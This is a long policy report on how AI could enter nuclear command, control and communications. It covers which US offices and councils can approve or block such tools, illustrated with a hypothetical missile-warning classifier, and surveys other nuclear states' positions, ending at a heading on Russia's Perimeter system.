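# Who decides how nuclear-armed states adopt AI in command and control, when, and by what procedure

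## What nuclear command and control is, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command and control is the system through which a country's leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons and the armed forces carry out that decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each has people, machines and rules for detecting an attack, choosing a response and passing on the order. The United States is now replacing much of its equipment, parts of which date from the Cold War, so what role artificial intelligence (AI) should have in the system has become a practical question.

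Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the national leader's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through a chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority: sensors, networks, computers, command posts, procedures and people. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that people often confuse the two. The difference matters for AI because software can change NC3 a great deal while NC2 formally stays the same. If a program starts to filter incoming warnings, a president who alone may order a launch keeps that authority but decides on the basis of what the program let through.

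American NC3 consists of some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include missile-warning radars, infrared satellites that watch for launches, hardened communications satellites, a flying command post for the president and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost the Defense Department $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, as noted in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology.

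Nuclear command and control has to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the leader properly orders their use, and must never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, equates the two halves with positive and negative control. The two conflict in design. Most American nuclear weapons, for instance, carry electronic locks that need a code before anyone can arm the weapon, and the designers accepted a slower launch in exchange for a last check on it. AI is usually promoted as a way to gain speed, which helps with "always" but may do nothing for "never", or may weaken it.

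### The five functions

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control: detection, warning and attack characterisation; adaptive nuclear planning; decision-making conferencing; receiving and executing presidential orders; and managing and directing forces. (Older American doctrine uses slightly different categories: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction.) An AI tool would do a different job in each function.

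Warning starts with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which track the missile in flight. Computers compare the signals with preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the American system an alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor, a rule engineers call dual phenomenology because the sensors rely on different physics. The alert then goes to command centres, where officers check it against other data before passing it up. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could help at this stage by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, sorting real tracks from false ones, and recognising when a faulty sensor has caused the alarm. But Agahi notes that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a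 threat, which depends on political context that the software may lack.

Using one model to combine satellite and radar data can undermine the two-sensor rule. The rule protects against error because a fault in a satellite is unlikely to appear in a radar at the same moment. If the model merges both streams into a single score, a fault in the model affects both at once, and an officer who sees only the score has no independent check.

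Planning means preparing strike options and revising them as circumstances change. Established planning software works from fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, compare and re-rank options continuously as intelligence arrives. The practical motive is speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces, said in November 2024 that it would be better to offer a president options after a couple of minutes than after a couple of hours (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). Hays sees a danger in this speed because software might propose a pre-emptive strike faster than political leaders can examine the idea.

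Conferencing is the discussion that connects the leader with advisers and commanders. The Department of Defense says in its nuclear matters handbook that any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation. If missiles are in flight, the president has tens of minutes at best to decide. AI could summarise reports for the participants, model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions to each option, or point out an option the staff had missed. This is decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends for a human who decides. Of the five functions, conferencing brings AI closest to the decision, since a president with ten minutes will hear little more than a summary.

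Once the president has decided, the order must reach submarines, bombers and missile crews, perhaps after an attack has destroyed part of the network. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a conference in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for the message, because a human operator cannot tell which of many possible routes an enemy has compromised. AI might also look for anomalies when orders are authenticated. But Hays warns that software that was corrupted or fed false data at this stage could damage the control it was meant to strengthen.

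Managing forces covers the readiness, maintenance and movement of weapons and crews. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force, speaking on the same panel as Neuman, proposed using AI to predict equipment failures and schedule upgrades. After a nuclear strike, software could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which forces survived. Many of these uses are routine, but their output feeds planning, so a wrong estimate of which submarines can fire changes the options presented to the president.

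### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s. The American air-defence network SAGE used them to process radar data, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System automatically filtered clutter from radar returns. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites used software to pick out missile plumes from background heat. People who say that AI has been in NC3 for decades usually mean programs like these, though whether such programs count as AI depends partly on how one defines the term.

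Rule-based automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote. For example, if the heat exceeds a given level and the path is ballistic, the program raises an alert. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that security planners have historically preferred such systems because their reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

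In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, often with the right answer attached, instead of writing its rules themselves. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A narrow model does one job, such as classifying objects in radar data, and can do it better than hand-written rules when the patterns are complicated. It also needs retraining when conditions change. Militaries have plenty of data on missile tests and space launches but none on a large nuclear attack, so developers have to simulate one to train a model for nuclear warning.

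Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and can summarise, translate, draft and answer questions on subjects they were not specifically built for. This breadth makes them useful to a staff officer but hard to test, because there is no fixed list of inputs. In September 2025, Shanahan judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have become much more capable since, though this helps less with their opacity than with the other two faults. Developers also use these models to build agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

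From here on, this report uses one hypothetical system as an example, a machine-learning classifier that scores possible missile launches for a national warning centre. It gives each track that satellites and radars report a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the track is more likely to be a real missile. Officers see the score beside the sensor data and decide whether to report an attack to their superiors.

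### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

Officials usually answer worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. Strictly, the phrase means that a defined step cannot happen until a person acts. A human on the loop has a weaker role, because the machine proceeds unless the person stops it. With the example classifier, an officer is in the loop if no alert leaves the warning centre until that officer confirms it. The officer is on the loop if an alert goes out automatically thirty seconds after any score above 0.9 unless the officer cancels it. Under time pressure, an officer who hesitates holds back the alert in the first case and lets it go out in the second.

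A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little until someone specifies which step it covers. On the 2025 panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force was talking about the decision to use a weapon, which he said would always belong to the president. Neuman was talking about communications, where the human would make sure that the data were right. TWZ summarised the officials' position as a need for humans to be "in or at least on the loop", which covers both arrangements. The US government's formal wording since 2022, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, is broader than Gebara's. It requires a human to stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. A launch classifier informs such decisions, but the wording leaves open whether each of its scores counts as a critical action.

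An officer who confirms every high score also meets the definition of a human in the loop but provides no safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence, makes this more likely. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and stress is extreme. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that if AI shortens the time available so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of.

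### What is in use and what is planned

Automation is common in American NC3 today. Saltini and colleagues list four examples: algorithms that characterise a possible attack from sensor data, systems that track the readiness of nuclear forces, software at STRATCOM and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) that presents options and their consequences, and systems that compose an authenticated launch message once a human has decided. All four can run on fixed rules. In November 2026, Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor reports.

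Public evidence of machine learning in the system is thinner. Mishra and Reiner point to Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture; press accounts of it date from 2021. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), the defence analysts Scharre and Depp wrote that the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3, but that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

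Other projects are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. It is the closest real counterpart to the example classifier. In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was looking for AI that could make sense of confusing missile-defence data, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The specification requires the system to issue alerts with a confidence level within five seconds of new data arriving, and preferably within two, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме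 ракети й дрони* (2026). At STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, its current commander, Admiral Richard Correll, described modernising NC3 and integrating AI as parts of one large effort, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

Experts disagree about how far nuclear-armed states have integrated AI into NC3. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that the integration of advanced AI was very likely under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had given the American nuclear weapons laboratories access to their models. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning or command network, so the partnerships are weak evidence about NC3. Two months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony of March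 2025, in which he described "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The public record supports a position between these two: machine learning in supporting roles such as cyber defence and data fusion, older automation in more central roles, and a stated intention to go further. Much of the system is classified, so a more advanced tool could be in use without outside analysts knowing.

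### How AI arrives without a single decision

There may never be a moment when somebody decides to put AI into nuclear command and control, though the debate often assumes one. It is more useful to define an adoption decision as any choice to fund, connect, rely on or update an AI system within NC3, whether or not anyone formally calls it a decision. Different people make these choices in different years.

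One place to look for AI in NC3 is the budget, which is organised by programmes such as radars, satellites and aircraft. For space-based missile warning and tracking, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $3.5 billion and assumed another $9.4 billion from separate legislation. A classifier is a small part of a programme that size and may never have its own budget line. Another place to look is software updates. The military periodically upgrades its warning radars and the system that combines their data, and an upgrade can change how a machine tells one object from another without changing the hardware or its name. A missile-defence radar that Raytheon delivered in May 2025 came with new software for more precise target discrimination.

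Data links matter because they carry one system's output into another. According to InternetUA, the Defense Innovation Unit wants its threat-analysis software to exchange data with automated command-and-control systems. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that commanders also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Both projects are for missile defence, but some missile-defence radars also provide nuclear warning. An AI tool approved for shooting down missiles may therefore be one data link away from the assessment that reaches the president.

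Habits of use are the hardest to see from outside. Suppose a program office funded the example classifier to reduce false tracks in missile defence. An engineer later linked it to the warning centre so that officers could consult its scores. An update then sorted the display by score, and after a quiet year the officers had stopped opening the sensor data for tracks scoring below 0.5. By then, the classifier's scores determined which tracks officers examined, although no one had approved it for that purpose.

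AI can also shape a nuclear decision from outside NC3. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses AI to find objects in surveillance imagery. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (June 2026) describes an agent meant for military commanders in general. None of these is a nuclear system, but a leader weighing nuclear use wants to know where the enemy's forces are, what they are doing and how the conventional fighting is going, and such tools increasingly provide that information.

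Shanahan considers this indirect route "all but certain", whatever states do about NC3 itself, and worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. An analyst might use a language model to condense fifty reports on troop movements. The summary goes into a regional assessment, and the assessment into a briefing on nuclear options, where nothing in the text shows where the model omitted something. At a minimum, Shanahan wants a rule requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Even that rule would not cover a summary originally written for another purpose.

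## Who can approve AI in the American system

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The defence secretary and the senior officers on the conference call can advise against an order but cannot veto it. The one known qualification, which Hays explains, is that if the ground command centres stop working, a flag officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing authority down.

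Changing the command and control system is a separate power, and nobody holds all of it. A president could settle any question about the system by directive, but presidents do not normally review the software in a warning centre. Pentagon offices do that work, and each controls part of the process. One writes the requirement, another controls the funding, and another can refuse to approve the change. An AI tool can therefore receive several approvals without any official having decided whether nuclear warning should depend on it.

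### What each office can start, fund or stop

The Secretary of Defense has the widest powers. The secretary can start a programme, cancel it or move it to another office within the budget Congress provides, and also assigns responsibilities. In 2018 James Mattis, then secretary, made the commander of STRATCOM the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise. The commander took charge of operations, requirements and systems integration, while the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment took charge of resources and purchasing. A later secretary could change this division of responsibilities by memo.

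As enterprise lead, the STRATCOM commander can start an AI project by stating a military need for it, and can object that a proposed component does not fit the rest of the network. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center does the planning and engineering behind these judgments. The commander also influences the order in which technologies arrive. General Cotton drew up a roadmap for NC3 technology, and a senator asked how far he had carried it out at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2025. At Admiral Correll's confirmation hearing that October, the senator who opened the hearing said the STRATCOM commander would need to continue the work (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). But STRATCOM buys little of the equipment itself. For a new radar or satellite ground station, it depends on a military service to budget for the project and sign the contract.

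The services therefore do most of the buying. Space Systems Command, which buys for the Space Force, leads Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a programme to overhaul the ground systems for the next generation of infrared warning satellites. FORGE is partly meant to improve data fusion, so the example classifier would fit well within it. The Air Force has designated NC3 a weapon system in its own right, and the Navy flies the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. A service can fund an AI component, choose the contractor and accept the finished software, or end the project by leaving it out of the budget. When the component is one feature of a larger programme, the programme manager may be the most senior person who examines it.

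Three under secretaries supervise parts of this work. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment manages NC3 purchases as a portfolio and has the strongest civilian influence over them. The under secretary for policy writes the department's rules on nuclear use and autonomous weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering can start experiments, including at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose Assured Autonomy programme looked for ways to certify how an AI system will behave in hostile or unfamiliar settings. Below them, an assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, chemical and biological defence oversees nuclear modernisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise and do not command forces, but their vice chairman sits on both councils that coordinate nuclear matters.

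Two offices are responsible for software in general. The chief information officer sets the department's cybersecurity rules, which require a named official to accept the risk in writing before a program runs on a military network. This comes closest to an approval that every AI tool must get, but the official judges whether an attacker could get in, not whether officers should trust the output. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a role closer to judging the output. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes the CDAO as responsible for AI assurance, testing and algorithmic oversight across the department. The office can write guidance and offer expertise, but no published rule appears to let it stop an NC3 programme.

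### Two councils with overlapping mandates

Disagreements among these offices can go to one of two councils. In January 2013 Congress gave the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, the task of "coordinating and providing guidance and oversight on" NC3 systems. That December it transferred the task to a new council. According to Defense One's *Congress Wants Pentagon to Upgrade Nuclear Command and Control* (2013), lawmakers wanted the new council to find and reduce weaknesses in NC3 technology and to oversee assessments of the system's performance.

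The second council is the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System, whose membership Congress set in the U.S. Code. Its co-chairs are the acquisition under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members are the under secretary for policy, the commander of STRATCOM, the director of the National Security Agency, the chief information officer and, since December 2022, the director of the White House Military Office, which supports the president's own communications. The defence secretary may add other officers of the department. The council still exists in law, and the amendment history in the U.S. Code records no change since the 2022 amendment. None of the seven named members is an AI official or the under secretary for research and engineering.

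A launch classifier clearly falls within this council's remit, because Congress added tactical warning and attack assessment systems to its duties in 2016, but the council might never learn of the classifier. It tracks projects mainly through a database, which Congress ordered in 2017 and assigned to the chief information officer. The database covers every NC3 purchase that has passed a formal starting point called a Materiel Development Decision. For each one it records test dates, contract type, a register of risks, several measures of technical readiness and other details. The required information does not include whether the programme contains machine learning, and a classifier that arrives in a software update would probably share the entry of the larger programme around it. The co-chairs might use the last item on the list, which covers other critical elements that affect a programme's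 stability, to ask about machine learning.

The Nuclear Weapons Council has regained some authority. In December 2025 Congress amended the U.S. Code section *Nuclear Weapons Council* to make the council "the primary mechanism" for unifying nuclear deterrence activities across the two departments. The phrase is broad enough to cover warning and communications, and Congress did not say how it fits with the oversight council's mandate, so a dispute about AI in early warning could now plausibly go to either council. Four people sit on both, which makes the overlap less serious. They are the under secretaries for acquisition and policy, the vice chairman and the commander of STRATCOM. The Nuclear Weapons Council also includes the research under secretary and the head of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programme, while the oversight council also includes specialists in networks, codes and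 presidential communications.

### The executive rules, and where they stop

The best-known rule is the human-in-the-loop commitment in the Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The present administration has probably left it in place. Cotton repeated its wording in his written testimony of March 2025, two months after the change of president, and added that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and accountability. The Congressional Research Service still quoted the wording in 2026. No known public document of the present administration withdraws the commitment or restates it at presidential level.

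Correll gave STRATCOM's next annual testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March 2026. In August, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he argued that the United States needs to coordinate autonomous systems with human control and to protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. Coordination is a weaker demand than a rule that a person must act, but the remark is poor evidence of a retreat on nuclear policy because Correll was discussing warfare in general, with drones in Ukraine as an example.

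A larger weakness of the commitment is that no public rule names the official who decides which actions are "critical" or the one who certifies that a given program complies. Hays also points out that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3, and attributes this to both prudence and ambivalence. Because the lack of a decision is not a prohibition, a program manager is left free to add a classifier and treat it as ordinary modernisation.

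Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is much stronger than the human-in-the-loop commitment because it specifies which officials must decide and when. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Before developing certain kinds of autonomous weapon, a service must get approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It needs a second approval before fielding the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research.

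However, the directive applies to systems that select or engage targets and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only provides information. The senior review would therefore not apply to the example classifier, which only gives an officer a number. If engineers put the same code into the fire control of a missile interceptor, the directive might well cover it. This is odd, because a mistake in the warning centre could contribute to a nuclear launch, which is far worse than wasting an interceptor missile.

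The Pentagon may also be about to change who manages military autonomy. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leaders of an effort called Project Agincourt set deadlines two months later for developing the proposal. The new command would be an obvious centre of expertise on autonomy, but warning software might fall outside its charter, as it falls outside the directive, because it leaves every action to people.

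The Pentagon's Instruction 3150.02, dated 17 December 2024, governs nuclear surety, the programme of rules and inspections that keeps weapons safe, secure and under control. The long-standing American surety standards call for positive measures against accidental detonation, inadvertent or unauthorised arming and launch, and theft or seizure. They apply to the weapon, the people who handle it and the equipment that can arm or release it. A classifier in a warning centre does not handle, arm or release a weapon, and its characteristic failure is a false warning. If a false warning persuaded a president to retaliate, the order would be authentic, the codes would be correct and the crews would be acting properly. On their face, rules against unauthorised use do not cover an authorised launch based on bad information.

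After two false alarms, the Pentagon did address bad information directly. A training tape at NORAD produced false signs of a Soviet attack in 1979, and a faulty computer chip did the same in 1980. Hays connects these episodes with later guidance on confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor. The guidance, which Hays quotes from the Pentagon's nuclear matters handbook, describes how independent sources help but does not forbid merging them. An engineer who proposed combining satellite and radar data into one score would not obviously break a published rule.

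### The example classifier from proposal to daily use

No public document sets out the whole approval route for AI in American nuclear warning. The table reconstructs a likely route from the offices' published duties, although classified instructions may fill some of the gaps. It follows the classifier from its start as a feature of a Space Force ground system to the point where officers in the warning centre rely on it.

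| Step | Who must agree | Who may object | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The program manager | STRATCOM, which sets NC3 requirements | Whether a new software feature needs a new requirement |
| Funding | The service, the defence secretary and Congress | The acquisition under secretary | Whether anyone notices the classifier inside a larger budget line |
| Building and testing | The program manager, on the testers' evidence | The CDAO, if somebody consults it | Who sets the acceptable rates of error |
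| Connection to the warning centre | The official who accepts the cyber risk, and the owner of the receiving system | STRATCOM and the oversight council | Who protects the independence of the two sensors |
| First operational use | The commander responsible for the warning centre | STRATCOM, as a recipient of the warning | Whether each score counts as a critical action |
| Growing reliance | Nobody, formally | Any officer who notices | Who must reopen the approval |
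| Retraining and updates | The program manager | The warning centre | How large a change requires a fresh decision |

At the start, almost everything depends on whether the program manager describes the idea as a new capability or as an improvement to data fusion, which FORGE is already meant to provide. Either description would be honest. Calling it a new capability gives STRATCOM a reason to examine it as a requirement. If the manager calls it an improvement, it can go ahead under a requirement that officials approved years earlier for a different technique.

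Choosing a classifier's error rates involves the central policy question of nuclear command, how to balance "always" against "never". Suppose that officers look closely only at tracks above a cut-off score. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 might reduce false alarms from thirty a year to two, but increase the share of real missiles missed from one in a thousand to one in fifty. The higher cut-off therefore favours "never" over "always". This decision would seem to belong to the commander of STRATCOM, or to civilians above the commander, but in practice an engineer may be able to change the cut-off in an afternoon by editing a settings file. The public rules described above do not assign responsibility for setting it.

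Connection is probably the best opportunity to stop the project, because it needs the consent of both the official who accepts the cyber risk and whoever runs the receiving system, which is not STRATCOM. During the Cold War, the United States kept attack assessment, led by NORAD, separate from control of the bombers and missiles, and NORAD still provides the warning. NORAD is a joint American and Canadian command, so Canada may also take an interest in changes to its procedures. The cyber official has a checklist, and NORAD will want to know whether the display works. Neither has a clear duty to ask whether the officers now receive data from both kinds of sensor through a single model.

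A person also has to know about a project to object to it. Hays names excessive compartmentalisation, or restricting secrets to small groups, and proprietary software as among the main barriers to holding AI systems to account. A CDAO specialist who understands how classifiers fail may lack the clearance to see a particular classifier, and the officers with clearance may have no training in machine learning.

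In daily use, the classifier can move from a harmless role to a dangerous one while its code stays the same. Hays provides an illustrative scale of risk. Monitoring the health of warning sensors is low risk. Automated triage in a command centre, which changes how leaders see events, is medium risk. Threat assessment by an opaque or unverified model that cuts into the time people have to decide is high risk. A classifier that flags faulty sensor readings starts as low risk. It becomes medium risk when the display sorts tracks by its score, and high risk when officers under pressure report an attack because the score is high. Each move may follow from a change in routine. The scale comes from a think-tank study, so no office has to apply it.

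The program office that wrote the original system can normally issue updates to it. If retraining improves the classifier's average result but makes it worse at recognising one rare type of submarine-launched missile, the warning centre may learn of this only from a note accompanying the release. Somebody should have to decide when an update changes a system enough to count as a new one. The program manager, NORAD or STRATCOM could reasonably do this, but no public rule assigns the duty to any of them.

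### Whether to reorganise

Hays argues that although STRATCOM was appointed lead, "too many responsibilities remain divided" among organisations, which harms integration, unity of effort and priority-setting. The classifier's route supports this argument. Consolidating these responsibilities would have a precedent. In 2009, after serious failures in the handling of nuclear weapons, the Air Force created Global Strike Command to bring its scattered nuclear responsibilities together.

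But Hays's own history gives a reason to keep some division. During the Cold War, NORAD judged whether an attack was real, while the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, would have responded to it. Hays credits this separation with easing the pressure for a hasty launch. A reform that put warning, requirements, testing and approval under one commander would make someone responsible for questions that divided offices leave unassigned, such as the classifier's cut-off score, but it would also remove the chance for an office with different duties to object.

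The case for leaving STRATCOM in charge rests on knowledge and accountability. Its staff understand how a warning leads to a conference call and then to an order. Its commander has to advise the president based on what the system reports, and so has good reason to distrust a tool that is merely impressive. Adding offices to the process would also delay the replacement of old equipment, which carries its own risks. In 2024 Cotton called for research into the cascading risks and emergent behaviours that AI might bring into nuclear decisions, which suggests that the command is aware of the problem.

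Two facts weaken that case. First, Cotton told senators in 2025 that STRATCOM needed data scientists with expertise in AI, so by his account the command was short of the people who would have to judge these systems. Second, STRATCOM is also the customer. Cotton described AI in his testimony as a means to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and an organisation that has said it needs speed is badly placed to be the only judge of whether a fast tool is safe enough. STRATCOM's formal position as enterprise lead also does not fully solve the coordination problem, because the services would still hold the contracts.

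A Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow proposes a middle course. Five bodies would write a standard method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems: STRATCOM, DARPA, the offices of the under secretary for policy and the assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the CDAO would then apply it together, with the CDAO handling technical assurance and STRATCOM supplying operational knowledge. DARPA and the CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. According to the memo, the council has deep knowledge of weapons, policy and military operations but no member whose job is AI, so it may overlook hazards such as invented output or automation bias.

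Pairing STRATCOM with the CDAO is the strongest part of the proposal because it keeps the operational command involved and brings in an office that did not ask for the tool. The main weakness is that the memo describes risk assessments that officials complete and understand, but does not specify what happens if the two offices disagree. If STRATCOM can go ahead over the CDAO's objection, the CDAO has only an advisory role. Otherwise, the CDAO can veto nuclear warning equipment, and the Pentagon would have to decide who can overrule it in an emergency.

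The case for the proposed seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council is less convincing. DARPA already reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is a member, and in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the same official. The council can therefore get AI advice through that official if its members choose to. Full membership would probably require a change in the law, since Congress lists the six members by office. The subcommittees are more flexible because, as the Federation of American Scientists memo notes, the statute does not fix their number or form. In 2019 Congress took a lighter approach with four budget and cost officials, requiring them to attend the council's meetings as advisers without making them members.

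More importantly, the memo may have picked the wrong council. The other council is explicitly responsible for warning and attack assessment, and it is the one without the research under secretary or any AI official. The defence secretary could appoint the head of the CDAO to that council now, under the existing power to add officers of the department. This would be easier than a reorganisation and would leave STRATCOM as enterprise lead.

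An extra council seat would still not have affected the classifier, because nobody was obliged to bring it to any council. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires a service to seek approval from named officials before it develops certain autonomous weapons and again before it fields them. An equivalent for warning software could require a signature from outside the program office before an AI output first appears on a warning display, and another whenever the officers' procedures come to depend on that output. The second signature would be harder to enforce, because the officers may not notice that their procedures have come to depend on it.

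## Who decides in the other eight nuclear-armed states

The American approval route for AI has gaps, but most of the offices along it publish their duties. The other eight nuclear-armed states reveal much less. Outsiders know roughly who may order a nuclear strike in each, but seldom who approves the software in a warning centre. Shanahan says that in some of these states the line between the leader's authority and the systems that support it is even less clear than in the United States. Four questions apply to each country: who may order nuclear use, which body runs and buys the command system, what the state has said about AI in it, and who outside the executive can check its decisions.

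Practically every nuclear-armed state appears to give a single leader the formal authority to order nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. But Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish this authority from the ability to use the weapons. Other people have to verify the leader's order, pass it on and carry it out. Most states apply a two-person rule at several points in this process. For example, two officers may have to turn keys together, or launchers and warheads may need separate orders. If a program checked codes in place of one of the two officers, fewer people could stop a mistaken order.

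The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That October, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025), also published by SIPRI, listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. That leaves the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan.

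*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) examined the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It found that all five considered fully automated nuclear decisions unacceptable but saw AI as useful for early warning, decision support and communications. They had barely discussed how AI in these supporting roles might affect nuclear decisions.

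### Russia

Russia's 2014 military doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the president prepares the authorisation jointly with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each is believed to have a nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, which is a portable terminal connected to the Kazbek command network. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that authorisation requires a code from at least two of the three terminals, which would mean the president cannot act alone. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the minister and the chief could block an order, and note that the briefcases are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have used nuclear weapons without the approval of his prime minister, Vladimir Putin.

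Russia's General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the forces. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, run their own central command post in a bunker near Moscow. A separate directorate of the defence ministry looks after the warheads. Much less is publicly known about who buys the software. Saltini describes a state-centred model in which the Kremlin tightly controls military development and can keep funding critical projects, even though sanctions and emigration have hurt commercial AI. Putin has personally supported modernisation, telling officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020).

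The most direct Russian statement about AI comes from Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in a December 2024 interview that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations and that even this technology had not been fully studied. Su and colleagues, who translate the interview, treat it as a sign that Russia wants people to keep the decision. But Karakaev objected because the technology was immature, so his objection could weaken as it improves. The missile forces' own encyclopaedia lists decision support, missile guidance and expert systems as relevant areas of AI, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

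Russian warning systems have long relied on automation to an unusual degree. Ryabikhin explains that the designers of the Soviet early-warning system wanted messages to be generated as automatically as possible. They first planned a visual channel through which an operator would also assess satellite data, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write and repeatedly test the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and may be affected by emotion. The system now raises the threat level by itself. The operator reports the warning through a separate channel and may argue that it is an error and should go no further. The operator apparently cannot stop the message directly, and so has less control than a human on the loop.

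In a famous counterexample to the designers' argument, the Soviet satellite system Oko falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. The design philosophy still suggests, though this is an inference, that the example classifier would meet less resistance in a Russian warning centre than in an American one. The designers took the task away from operators decades ago, so a learned algorithm would only replace an older one.

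There is no public sign that Russia's parliament or courts can inspect any of this. The safeguards outsiders can identify, such as requiring two duty officers to act at the same time to launch a missile, are all inside the armed forces.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"
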